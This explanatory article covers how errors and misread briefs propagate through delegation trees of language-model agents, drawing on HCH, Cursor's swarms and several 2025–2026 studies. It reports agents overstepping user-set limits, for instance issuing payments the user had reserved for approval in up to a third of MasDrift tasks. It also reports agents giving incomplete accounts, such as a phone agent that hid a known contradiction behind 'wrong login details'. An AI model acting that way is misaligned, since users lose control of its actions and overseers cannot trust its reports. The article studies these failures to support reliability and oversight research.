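# Error propagation in hierarchies of AI agents, and detecting it by running subproblems more than once

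## Chains of delegation and the errors that travel in them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, taking an action such as a web search or a file edit, reading the result and choosing the next action. When a task is too large for one agent, a common approach is to have one agent split it, hand the parts to other agents and combine what they return. Those agents may split their parts again, which creates a hierarchy with one agent at the top, called a delegation tree. A misread instruction or a wrong result can pass through several levels of the tree and spoil the final answer, because most of the agents build on work that they did not do and cannot see. One proposed safeguard is to have several agents solve the same subproblem and to compare their answers.

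A manager is an agent that delegates subproblems and combines the results; much of the literature calls it an "orchestrator". A worker is an agent that does a subproblem itself and reports to a manager. A manager sends instructions down to a subordinate in a brief, and the subordinate sends its result back up in a report. A manager in the middle of the tree reads a brief from above, writes new briefs for the agents below it, and condenses their reports into its own. A worker two levels below the top agent therefore receives that agent's instructions only as the middle manager paraphrased them, and the top agent receives only the middle manager's summary of the worker's findings.

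Designers deliberately restrict what each agent sees. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job fills that window with detail. An agent that handles the whole task tends to lose sight of the goal or do its current piece badly. But when each agent sees only part of the work, the agent best able to notice a mistake may never see the text that contains it.

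### The ideal tree and the working ones

The idealised chain of delegation comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (2018) imagined a man named Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on without end. Christiano named the process HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", and proposed it as the best precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgment, though he granted that it had plenty of problems. Vaniver, a commenter on the post, explained that a copy that cannot answer its question could split it into smaller ones. A Hugh who faces a mathematical conjecture asks for lemmas A, B and C, the copy working on A asks for smaller lemmas, and the proofs are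 passed back up until the first Hugh can finish. Christiano conceded that if the chain of questions never ends, the definition does not fix a single answer. Another commenter asked what ten levels could achieve if each person had one day and ten questions. Christiano guessed at something like going from no calculus to general relativity, at least in a strengthened version of the model, and added that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree, with every question used, takes about 1.1 billion person-days. Versions that can be built therefore limit the number of calls, as in Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, where HCH is the limiting case with no cap. Christiano's proposal to make such trees reliable by running several copies and voting grew out of the same line of work.

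Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, arrived at a similar structure after flatter designs failed. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Wilson Lin described how its tree of language-model agents built a web browser over a week. In one of the failed designs, agents of equal rank coordinated through a shared file, but they held its locks too long, and twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three. In the successful design, a root planner is responsible for the user's whole request and writes no code. When a planner's share looks divisible, it creates a subplanner to handle one part, and the subplanner can do the same. Workers pick up single tasks. They know nothing of the larger system, don't talk to other workers, and send one written handoff to the planner that requested the task. The handoff can also include concerns, deviations and findings, so workers have at least one way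 to pass doubts up the tree.

In July 2026, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* reported Cursor's test of a redesigned system with the same two roles. The system had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code, its tests or the internet. After four hours it passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models used, while runs of the old system ranged from 11% to 77%. Every configuration of the new system later reached 100%. Cursor ran and graded the experiment itself, but the figures still show that a tree of agents can be both large and productive, and that two trees running the same models for the same time can get very different results.

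Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is more explicit in its developer documentation about what the messages contain. A subagent (Anthropic's word for an agent that another agent starts) normally begins without the parent's conversation. The parent passes it only a written prompt, although the system may also load standing files such as project instructions. Only the subagent's final message returns to the parent, which may summarise it again in its own answer. A subagent can start subagents of its own. However, a "fork" starts with a copy of the whole conversation, and some subagents can message other named agents directly.

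Some research systems come closer still to HCH because every node runs the same model. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains a model to hand subtasks to new instances of itself and lets the model choose how many subtasks to create and how to word them. Siblings in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reason alone, with no shared memory or channel, and only the parent's side sees all of their results. These systems still differ from HCH because Christiano's argument depends on a prudent and wise human at every node, and a language model is not guaranteed to be either.

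### A bridge and thirteen agents

In a hypothetical case, a town closed a bridge to heavy lorries after a flood and wants to know whether it can reopen the bridge to them. The town gives the question to the top agent of a delegation tree, which briefs three managers, each of which briefs three workers. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 agents.

| Manager | Its three workers |
|---|---|
| Loads | weight of traffic on the main span; strength of the span; wear from repeated crossings |
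| Inspection records | deck; piers; bearings |
| Ground | soil under the foundations; erosion by the river; settlement |

Safety depends on the peak load, the greatest weight the span must carry at one moment, for instance when lorries stand nose to tail in a jam. The top agent asks the loads manager for "the load from heavy lorries on the main span". The manager takes this to mean the average over a day and asks its traffic worker for that. The worker correctly calculates an average of 60 tonnes. The manager compares this with the 150 tonnes the span can bear and reports a load of 60 tonnes, well within capacity. The top agent meant the peak, so it reads the figure as the peak. The true peak is 180 tonnes, which is more than the span can bear, so the correct answer to the town is no.

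Another error starts at the bottom and goes up. The worker on piers finds that floating debris struck pier 3 and that the engineers ordered a test, which nobody has yet carried out. It reports that the piers can take heavy lorries if pier 3 passes the test. The inspection manager, condensing three reports into one, leaves out this condition and writes that the deck, piers and bearings are fit for heavy lorries. The top agent cannot tell from the shortened report that the piers' fitness still depends on a test.

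With both errors in place, the top agent tells the town that the bridge may reopen. Its reasoning from the three reports is sound.

### From a local error to a failed task

The word "error" is often used for three different things, all of which occur in the bridge example. A local error is a mistake by one agent that no other agent has used yet, such as the loads manager's misreading or the inspection manager's omission. Propagation occurs when other agents adopt that mistake as a premise of their own work. For example, the traffic worker calculates an average because its brief specifies one, and the top agent reasons from 60 tonnes. Failure is a wrong answer to the whole task.

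*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes how one agent's error can spread to others. Language-model agents have uneven abilities; an agent may summarise a financial report flawlessly but misread its graphs. Small changes of wording can alter their behaviour, long interactions can make them lose track of earlier instructions, and random sampling can make them respond differently to identical inputs. Any of these can produce a seed error. A human colleague might question a dubious figure, but according to the paper a language-model agent typically accepts it as valid and builds on it, as does the next agent. The paper adds that in a tree with a central manager the danger is greatest at the top, because a bad division of the task affects every agent below and the subordinates generally cannot see the full task. This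 explains how a small error can become a large failure, but experiments are needed to show how often it does.

No step in the sequence is inevitable. Suppose the settlement worker writes 8 metres instead of 8 millimetres. The ground manager will almost certainly notice and send the report back, so the local error doesn't propagate. Or suppose the loads branch correctly reports a peak of 180 tonnes, but the condition about pier 3 still disappears. The omission propagates to the top, but the final answer is still right because the span is too weak even without that condition. A test that checks only final answers would count this run as a success and leave the faulty reporting in place for the next bridge.

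Failure can also occur when no single agent has made a mistake. Cursor's engineers found that two planners, unaware of each other, would build the same component differently in different parts of the program, which they called "split-brain design". The older system, in its run with the model Grok 4.5, grew to 54 separate code packages, three of them for SQL, while its successor settled on nine. Each planner might have satisfied its own brief. On the bridge, the loads manager might assume that one lane stays closed and the ground manager that both reopen, and their reports would look compatible. Reid and colleagues warn that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe collection of agents. More accurate workers would reduce local errors but do little to prevent such clashes.

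### What one wants to detect and what one can observe

Any safeguard here targets divergence, which is a departure of some branch's work from what the top of the tree wanted, whether or not anyone can see it. No agent can measure divergence directly, because the briefs express only part of what the top wanted and no agent in the tree has all of it. During the browser project, Cursor's instructions asked agents to implement specifications. The agents followed the wording and spent their effort on obscure, rarely used features, and only the people who knew what they had meant by the instructions could see that anything was wrong.

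Disagreement, by contrast, is easy to observe. A manager can give one subproblem to several agents, called replicas, and compare their answers. It can then take a majority vote, accepting the answer that more than half of the replicas give, or raise a disagreement flag, which signals that the subproblem needs further checking. Both methods treat disagreement as evidence of divergence, but either can occur without the other.

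Suppose the loads manager knows it needs the peak load but carelessly asks three replicas for "the load". Two return the average of 60 tonnes and one returns the peak of 180. A majority vote would settle on 60 and hide the ambiguity in the brief, while flagging the disagreement would prompt the manager to check the brief. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a manager sent out instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Those subagents were not replicas, but the spread of their results still pointed to the vague brief.

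Now suppose the manager misreads the brief from above and explicitly asks for the average. Three replicas all return 60, but the divergence is as large as before. Running thirty replicas would not help, because the manager made the mistake above the level where the answers are compared. To expose it, the top agent would have to consult more than one loads manager. Replicas can also agree on a wrong answer because several workers make the same mistake, which is called a shared error.

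Replicas can also disagree when none of them is wrong. Three replicas asked how far the foundations have sunk might answer "8 millimetres", "less than a centimetre" and "no significant settlement". All three may be right, but a program that compares only the text would count them as three different answers.

Serial computing, in which a processor carries out one instruction after another, largely escapes this last problem. A bit has only two valid values, so a circuit can restore a slightly wrong voltage to the nearer one at every step, before small deviations add up. If a bit flips, a spare copy or a check bit can expose the error with little extra work, because two strings of bits either match or differ. *Scheduler-LLM separation exploits an error-correction asymmetry*, a note on a personal website, attributes the reliability of digital systems to a narrow range of possible outputs combined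 with redundant checks, and argues that correction is weaker and takes more resources for operations on meaning. Free text has no short list of valid messages against which to correct an error. A report that has lost its condition is as grammatical as one that has kept it, and deciding whether two reports mean the same thing takes a judgment, usually by another language model that can itself be wrong. Lin draws a similar contrast between Cursor's swarm and a compiler, which translates source code into machine code, writing that the compiler "preserves meaning at every step while the swarm is probabilistic at every one".

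## How small error rates add up over many levels

The simplest way to estimate the chance that a whole job succeeds is to multiply the chances that its steps succeed. If a job has s steps and each goes right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them go right is p^s. The proof in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) assumes that steps fail independently and that the final answer is correct if and only if every step is. If q = 1 − p is the chance that one step fails, the chance of success is at most exp(−qs). It therefore depends roughly on qs, the expected number of errors, so an agent that halves its error rate can attempt a job about twice as long with the same chance of success. At an error rate of 2% per step, a job of 35 steps is more likely than not to contain an error, and only 13% of 100-step jobs are free of errors.

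The rule also applies to a delegation tree, where some agents work in parallel, if the answer needs every agent to be right. If each of the 13 agents in the bridge example makes a mistake 2% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98^13, or about 23%. The chance of giving the town a wrong answer is somewhat lower, because some mistakes do no harm.

To have an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake, an agent must average no more than about one error per 1.4 million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that handles this many steps of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle by voting on each one. The error rate per step stayed stable as the puzzle grew, so it was reasonable to assume a constant p there. That assumption is less clearly reasonable for a tree in which each agent does a different kind of work.

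### When managers catch some of the errors

The figure of 23% leaves out any checking by managers. To include it, let e be the chance that a subordinate's report is wrong, b the number of subordinates, and d the chance that the manager catches a wrong report and gets it corrected. A given subordinate then gets a wrong report past the manager with probability (1 − d)e. None of the b subordinates does so with probability (1 − (1 − d)e)^b. The manager's own report is right only if this happens and the manager also makes no mistake itself, which has probability 1 − q. The chance e′ that the manager's report is wrong is therefore

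e′ = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − (1 − d)e)^b

Workers have no subordinates, so their error rate is q. Applying the formula once gives the error rate of the managers directly above them, and applying it again gives the rate one level higher. With d = 0, applying it twice to the bridge tree gives the same 23% as before.

When q and e are both small, the formula is close to e′ = q + b(1 − d)e. A manager's error rate is its own rate plus its subordinates' rate multiplied by R = b(1 − d). After n levels of managers, the error rate is about q(1 + R + R² + … + R^n). If R is below 1, meaning that checking removes errors faster than branching adds them, the error rate never rises much above q/(1 − R), however deep the tree. If R is above 1, each level passes up more error than it received, and the error rate climbs until wrong reports are so common that it has little room left to rise. Models of contagion have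 a threshold of the same form.

The table shows the chance that the top agent's answer is wrong in trees where every manager has three subordinates and every agent has an error rate of 2%. The values come from the exact formula.

| Levels of managers | Agents | No checking (d = 0) | Half caught (d = 0.5) | Four in five caught (d = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 4 | 7.8% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
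| 2 (the bridge tree) | 13 | 23.1% | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 40 | 55.4% | 14.7% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 364 | 99.9% | 31.0% | 4.6% |
| no limit | no limit | 100% | 77% | 4.8% |

With d = 0.8, the multiplier is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the error rate settles just under 5%. With d = 0.5, the multiplier is 1.5, and the error rate climbs towards 77%. In a tree as small as the bridge example, the two error rates are only 4% and 9%, so a test on a tree that size could easily miss the difference.

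Better agents help much less when R is above 1 than when it is below 1. With d = 0.8, halving q roughly halves the limit. With d = 0.5, the limit stays at about 76% even if q is almost zero, and cutting q tenfold only lets the tree grow by five or six more levels before it reaches the same error rate. The catch rate a manager needs also rises with the number of subordinates, because R is below 1 only when d is above 1 − 1/b. This means d must be above one half for two subordinates, two thirds for three, and nine tenths for ten. The limit rises gradually as R passes 1. With three subordinates, q = 2%, and d exactly 2/3, the error rate settles at about 22%.

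All of these numbers are illustrative. The formula assumes that agents err independently, that every error is equally serious, and that a manager that accepts a wrong report always produces a wrong report itself, which stays wrong unless the next manager up catches it. It also assumes that d is the same for every error at every level, which is probably the least realistic assumption. A manager will nearly always catch an absurd figure such as 8 metres of settlement, but the top agent had almost no chance of catching the 60-tonne load, because nothing in the report looked odd.

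Suppose managers catch 80% of workers' errors because four errors in five are obvious and the fifth is invisible to everyone above. The average catch rate at the first level is still 80%, but 0.4% of the time an agent makes an error that no manager will catch. The chance of a wrong answer is now 77% instead of 4.6% in the tree of 364 agents, and 6.6% instead of 3.9% in the bridge tree. Errors that survive one check are likely to survive the next, so a catch rate measured at one level is a poor guide to how often a deep tree gives a wrong answer.

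There is little direct evidence on what d is for language-model agents. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to where each failure began. In 68 runs (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those 68 no agent acted on it. In 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but no response fully removed the error. The usual response was to plan again while keeping the false belief that had caused the problem.

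These figures don't estimate d, because the sample contains only failures and so leaves out any run that an agent rescued. A language model also annotated the runs, and the researchers have not yet compared its judgments with those of human annotators. Still, the result suggests that agents could have caught many of the missed errors with information they already had, so managers might raise d by reading what they have more carefully.

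### Errors passed from one agent to the next

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, measured how false claims change along a chain of agents. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics such as DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and everything that earlier agents had written, and wrote its own version. The researchers split each answer into single claims and compared these with verified facts, using both a similarity measure and a language model as judge. This gave a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where higher means more unsupported or false content. The amplification factor is the last agent's score divided by the first agent's, so a factor above 1 means that errors grew along the chain.

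Errors shrank as text passed along the chain. The final error score was 0.84 times the initial score with two agents and 0.64 times with three, where it fell from 0.42 to 0.27. At each step, the next agent corrected 35% of false claims, made 19% less wrong, left 21% as wrong as before and made 7% worse. Most of the rest disappeared from the text. Factual accuracy, which the researchers scored separately, fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, because the later agents removed some true content along with the false.

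The shrinkage is probably smaller than these factors suggest. The reported averages match only if GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. For instance, LLaMA's average score is identical to the score of the last agent in the three-agent chains. A fall along the chain could therefore reflect a more cautious model at the end. When the researchers changed the order of the models in a separate comparison, chains that ended with LLaMA finished at 0.26 to 0.27, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 at 0.33 to 0.34. The last model had a large effect, but GPT-5.3 scored 0.42 when it went first, so reading other agents' answers seems to have helped it as well.

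It is also a chain, which is the easy case. Jamshidi and colleagues model each agent's score as a fixed multiple of the previous agent's score plus a contribution from the question, and errors stay bounded when the multiple is below 1. The tree formula gives the same condition for a manager with a single subordinate, where R is 1 − d, so any checking keeps errors bounded. With three subordinates, some checking may not be enough. If the errors a manager misses are the claims that stayed wrong or got worse, 1 − d is about 0.29 and R is 0.86, just under the threshold. If they also include the claims that improved but may still have been wrong, 1 − d is about 0.48 and R is 1.4. This is a very rough reading, but it shows that a team of agents can reduce errors in a chain and still be close to the threshold in a tree. The agents in these chains also saw everything written before them, while a manager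 in a tree sees only condensed reports.

### Predicting the spread from measurements of each agent

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) replaced the single number d with measurements of every agent. Their model is called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). They run a team twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error planted in the text that one or more agents receive. A language model compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed, for four types of error: false facts, hallucinations, departures from the source and irrelevant content.

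From these scores, REPA estimates two tables of numbers for each agent. The first describes how changes in the source text and in other agents' messages combine to change what the agent reads, and the second describes how a change in what it reads affects what it writes. The numbers in the second table are small for an agent that tends to correct errors and large for one that exaggerates them. REPA predicts the effect on the final answer by multiplying the tables along each path from the planted error to the end and adding up the results. The approximate tree formula does the same sum with cruder numbers, using b paths at each level and multiplying the error on each path by 1 − d. Because a real workflow has a limited number of steps, REPA's sum always ends, so it can make predictions even for a team that amplifies errors at every step.

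The test covered six arrangements of agents, including a hierarchy, a debate and a parallel vote, and three open models from the Qwen family. The questions required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Yu and colleagues fitted the tables on one set of questions and then used them to predict, on new questions, how strongly the final output would respond to errors planted in different places. The rank correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ordering. A simpler method that ignored the agents between the planted error and the final output reached 0.36 to 0.58. Tracking each agent therefore helped predict which errors would affect the output most. It helped much less in predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method.

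They repeated the exercise on ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark they built from seven knowledge topics and three sets of questions that need several facts each. Each of the ten has 100 questions for fitting, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The average error in size was 0.02 for DNA and 0.39 for photosynthesis, although photosynthesis still had a good rank correlation of 0.82. A designer could therefore use REPA to rank workflows by fragility, but not to measure how fragile each one is.

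Its scores also measure how much the text changes after a planted error, and a large change does not always mean a failed task. The judge used for the predictions saw labels naming the planted error, though it was told not to treat them as evidence. Yu and colleagues disclose this, but the labels may have made the measurements look cleaner than they were.

The same bookkeeping helps to find the source of a fault. The agent whose output has deteriorated most is often not the one at fault, since it may just have received bad input. Yu and colleagues subtracted from each agent's decline the part explained by declines in the agents supplying its input, then looked for the largest remainder. When they disabled one agent on purpose, this method found it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent with the largest change. In a related test, they disabled one or more agents and then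 restored a single agent chosen by the method. Accuracy rose from about 0.17 to about 0.31, close to the 0.32 of the team with no agents disabled.

### Where the simple product goes wrong

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the product rule directly. The researchers gave 19 models jobs that involved calling a series of online services, where later calls often depended on earlier ones. They work for Postman, which makes tools for developers who use such services. They measured how often each model completed each subtask on its own, multiplied these rates, and compared the product with how often the model completed a whole chain. For chains of two subtasks, both figures were about 84%. For chains of 20, the product predicted 41%, but the models achieved 74%. The test used single agents, not trees, and the figures leave out chains that no model ever completed, but the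 33-point gap is still large enough to cast doubt on the product rule for long chains.

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the grader checked only a chain's final result and the earlier steps it depended on. They call this a grading artefact, but something similar happens in a delegation tree, where some local errors never affect the answer. The second is that success is correlated within a session, so a model that does the early parts of a job well tends to do the later parts well too. Suppose an agent understands the job in half of its sessions and fails no steps, but misunderstands it in the other half and fails 10% of steps. Its average success rate per step is 95%, so the product rule predicts that it will complete 36% of 20-step jobs. But it will complete 56%, because its failures are concentrated in half of the sessions.

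*APIFlow-Bench* also reports that in 77% of the failed runs on 20-subtask chains, the model did all the work correctly and failed only in delivering the answer, for example by leaving out a field. Nearly all of these failures came from two of the test environments, so the share may not hold elsewhere. If it does hold in a tree of agents, an agent's reports would deserve more checking than its work.

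The product can also overestimate the chance of success. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, suggests that long runs stay free of errors less often than a constant error rate predicts, possibly because agents rarely detect and undo an early mistake. That reason doesn't quite support the claim, since the product rule already treats the first error as fatal. For the chance of an error-free run to fall faster than p^s, later steps must be more error-prone than earlier ones, perhaps because the agent's context has filled up, which is plausible for a single agent on a long job. A tree might avoid some of this by giving each worker a fresh context, though its managers still have to read everything that comes back.

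Errors that reach several agents at once change both calculations. The bare product overstates how many jobs fail, because mistakes that coincide spoil fewer jobs than the same number of mistakes spread evenly. In a tree that relies on checking, however, shared errors do more harm. When Yu and colleagues planted a factual error at one agent, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When they planted the same kind of error in material that several agents received, it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. A manager that has read the same wrong source as its workers will find their reports convincing, so its catch rate will be lowest for the errors that have spread furthest.

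## How instructions change meaning on the way down

A misread brief is a local error that good work further down the hierarchy cannot make up for. In the bridge example, the traffic worker did its sums correctly, but the town still got the wrong answer.

The mistake develops in four steps. The town wants the bridge to hold on its worst day, and it asks whether the bridge can reopen to heavy lorries. The top agent understands that the worst moment matters, but it describes its part of the problem as "the load from heavy lorries on the main span", without mentioning the worst moment.

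These words don't mention that the top agent will compare the load with the strength of the span. The loads manager therefore has to guess whether "load" means a peak, an average or a yearly total. It chooses the average, because one of its workers is studying wear from repeated crossings, and average traffic is a sensible figure for that. In its own brief, the manager then asks the traffic worker for the average over a day.

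By this point the ambiguity is gone. The traffic worker has an explicit and reasonable request, so it has nothing to ask about. Only the loads manager could have noticed, before writing its brief, that the phrase had two readings.

### Guesses that reach the worker as instructions

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) reports language models making guesses of this sort. The researchers gave four models lists of simple factual questions, such as the release years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. In one setup, a single agent ran all the web searches. In another, a manager without web access had to brief workers, each of which searched with a fresh context and returned only its answer. The manager and workers always ran the same model. Some questions were about facts the models could have learned in training, and others were about facts from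 2025 and 2026 that they could not have.

The managers often added details that the user had not given. When GPT-5 had to delegate, it named the medium, for example a novel, in up to 98% of its briefs about older books, and 93% of those additions were correct. For books published in 2026, only 6% of the additions were correct. For *The Night We Met*, a new novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told a worker to find the release year of the Lord Huron song of the same name. The worker answered 2015, which is right for the song. For another new novel, *The Calamity Club*, the brief asked about a film. The correct book appeared three times in the worker's search results, but the worker still guessed 1913, and the manager adopted the guess as its final answer.

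Single agents made wrong additions too, though 63% of GPT-5's additions for new books were correct when it searched alone. A single agent can also see both its own assumption and the search results that contradict it. In a tree, the manager makes the assumption and the worker sees the results that contradict it.

Averaged over all models and question sets, single agents and managers that had to delegate both got about 77% of the older facts right. On the newer facts, single agents got 75% and delegating managers 66%. Bad briefs don't explain all of this gap. GPT-5's biggest fall, from 89% to 35%, came on growth figures for 2025, where a brief that names a country and a year leaves little to misread. Other faults, such as web pages that workers could not open, probably matter more there.

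*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) surveys failures more broadly, which helps in comparing misread briefs with other kinds. It studied seven multi-agent systems and produced a taxonomy called MAST. Six experts read about 150 records of runs, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and built categories from the failures they saw. Three annotators then labelled 15 runs independently and refined the definitions until they reached a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. A language model, which had a kappa of 0.77 against the human experts, then labelled 1,642 runs.

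| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | repeating finished steps (15.7%); not recognising when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task specification (11.8%); losing conversation history (2.8%); disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); failing to ask for clarification (6.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); withholding information (0.9%) |
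| Verification | 23.5% | incorrect checks (9.1%); missing or incomplete checks (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

Cemri and colleagues count poor specifications as system design failures, a much wider group. The two modes closest to a misread brief are disobeying the task specification and failing to ask for clarification, which together make up 18.6% of the failure labels. One run can have several labels, so this is not the share of tasks that a bad brief spoiled. The study also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

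A worker can leave a bad brief uncorrected, as happened in one of the runs. A supervisor told the agent in charge of a phone app to log in with an email address as the user name. The phone agent had read in the app's documentation that the user name was a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor didn't ask why, and the logins kept failing.

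*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) is a later taxonomy that covers agents with separate private contexts, like the workers in a delegation tree. It notes that MAST comes from systems whose agents share a manager and a workspace. It treats "scope distortion" in delegation as a sharper form of disobeying the task specification. It also claims that repeated steps, the largest item in MAST, do not arise when each agent has its own context. That seems too strong, since the managers in *Lost in Delegation* sent a question out again after 8.8% of the correct answers they received about newer facts.

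### How much of the intent survives each level

Economists have studied the same problem in firms. Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, modelled a firm in which each subordinate satisfies a fraction a of the superior's intentions, where a is between 0 and 1. A firm with n levels has n − 1 handoffs between the head and the shop floor. If a is the same at every handoff, the fraction of the head's intentions that survives is

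A = a^(n−1)

With a = 0.9, the two handoffs in the bridge tree preserve 81% of the original intent. Four handoffs would preserve 66%, and seven would preserve less than half.

The model also explains why firms stop growing. If every manager has s subordinates, adding a level multiplies the wage bill by s but output by only a × s. Costs therefore grow faster than revenue, and beyond some number of levels, adding another loses money.

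Williamson based the idea of steady loss on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people retold a story or copied a drawing one after another. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) recount in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* that eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl, each from the previous copy, and the last one drew a recognisable cat. People who retold stories were often satisfied that they had left out nothing important. This matters for delegation because an agent that believes it has passed on the whole request has no reason to check.

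The weakest assumption is that no later level ever restores what an earlier one lost. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend it by arguing that if a superior's instruction arrives garbled, it would be odd for the correct version to reach the worker below. This is convincing when each level only copies the instruction, but less so when an agent can work out what the sender must have meant. For example, an engineer told to check a span against an average load would probably object. In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues tested, every agent could read the original question, and errors shrank along the chain.

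Economists have also disputed the assumption. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that with effective monitoring, errors need not build up, so a firm could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that no copy can be more faithful than its original. But a superior who inspects the work can compare it with what she wanted rather than with a copy of her instructions, so the objection doesn't rule out correcting errors.

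They also extend the model to repeated exchanges. A superior with a slightly distorted picture of the shop floor asks slightly worse questions, gets less useful answers and ends up with a worse picture. Control collapsed suddenly in eight of ten simulated runs of 100 rounds each. The collapse depends on their assumption that the quality of answers deteriorates faster than the quality of questions, which they modelled with a power of 1.2. A linear link between the two, which they considered unrealistic, produced no collapse. A manager's briefs could get worse in this way over a long job, but the simulation can't show how likely that is.

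Some parts of an agent's intent also matter more than others. The top agent's brief conveyed most of the intent, including the bridge, the span and the kind of vehicle, but leaving out the word "peak" was enough to reverse the answer.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured where in a tree of agents a limit set by the user is lost. In each of its 600 office tasks, the user sets such a limit. For example, the agents may prepare a batch of payments but must not issue any before the user approves, though they have the tools to do so. A language model read the record of each run and judged at which handoff, if any, the limit was weakened or lost. More than 70% of the losses occurred at the first handoff, whether the tree had one level of managers or three. If the limit had a 0.9 chance of surviving each of three handoffs, only 37% of the losses would occur at the first. The agent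 that first restates the user's request therefore seems more likely to weaken or lose the limit than the agents that pass the restatement on.

Agents in deeper trees still more often took actions that the user had reserved. They did so in 2.7% of tasks with one level of managers, 11.7% with two and 19.8% with three, compared with 1% or fewer for a single agent. Xu and colleagues explain that extra levels add more agents that can act after a limit is lost, but don't cause more limits to be lost.

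One comparison supports this explanation. When all the agents were GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, the limit dropped out of the briefs in about half of tasks, but agents overstepped it in only 1%. When the researchers kept Sol as the lead and used the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano for the workers, the limit dropped out about as often, but agents overstepped it in 25% of tasks. When all the agents were Nano, they overstepped it in about 9%. The Sol workers had apparently been staying within the limit even when their briefs omitted it.

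But in the same study's three-level trees of the model Qwen3.7 Plus, agents overstepped in 33.5% of tasks, while the judge found a weakened or missing limit in only 1.3%. The judge had caught 83% of the losses that humans found in a test sample, so it is unlikely to have missed nearly all the losses here. Most of these workers probably received the limit and ignored it. Deeper trees also had more handoffs and more exposure to tools, so Xu and colleagues don't attribute the increase to depth alone.

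### Could a careful tree repair the question?

If a request is distorted mostly when someone first puts it into words, careful work lower in the hierarchy may not help much. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, and a commenter named Joe argued about this online in a discussion of HCH, the idealised tree in which people consult copies of themselves.

Wentworth started from the failures of large bureaucracies. He wrote that superiors can't write instructions that cover every case, so their subordinates have to make many judgement calls. Above all, neat ways to split a problem are scarce, and people rarely find new ones, since anyone who could do so reliably would make a great deal of money. He didn't think selfish incentives were the main problem, because most people in bureaucracies mean well.

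His evidence was his own experience in and around growing organisations. Among language-model agents, Cursor's planners split the work badly and built the same component twice in different ways. But briefs also go wrong when the split is obvious. The managers in *Lost in Delegation* had a list of five book titles, which divides easily into five questions, and still sent workers to look for songs and films.

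Joe replied that for a capable and cautious person, this shows at most that HCH would be inefficient, and it was never meant to be efficient. He said it could spend more than 99% of its time making answers robust, with many teams trying different approaches and criticising each other. Wentworth answered that the problem limits what HCH can do at all, not just how efficiently it works. Someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake probably can't tell who is able to judge experts either. Similarly, if the top person's words fail to convey what they want, no one below can correct the error, because only the top person knows what they wanted.

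Joe answered that the top person should forward a complex question unaltered, without splitting it, to a community of teams. Some teams would attempt an answer while others criticised and summarised. Each brief would carry a pointer to the question it came from, so that anyone could look up the context. People at every level would ask explicitly about ambiguities and misunderstandings, and redundancy would help catch any that remained.

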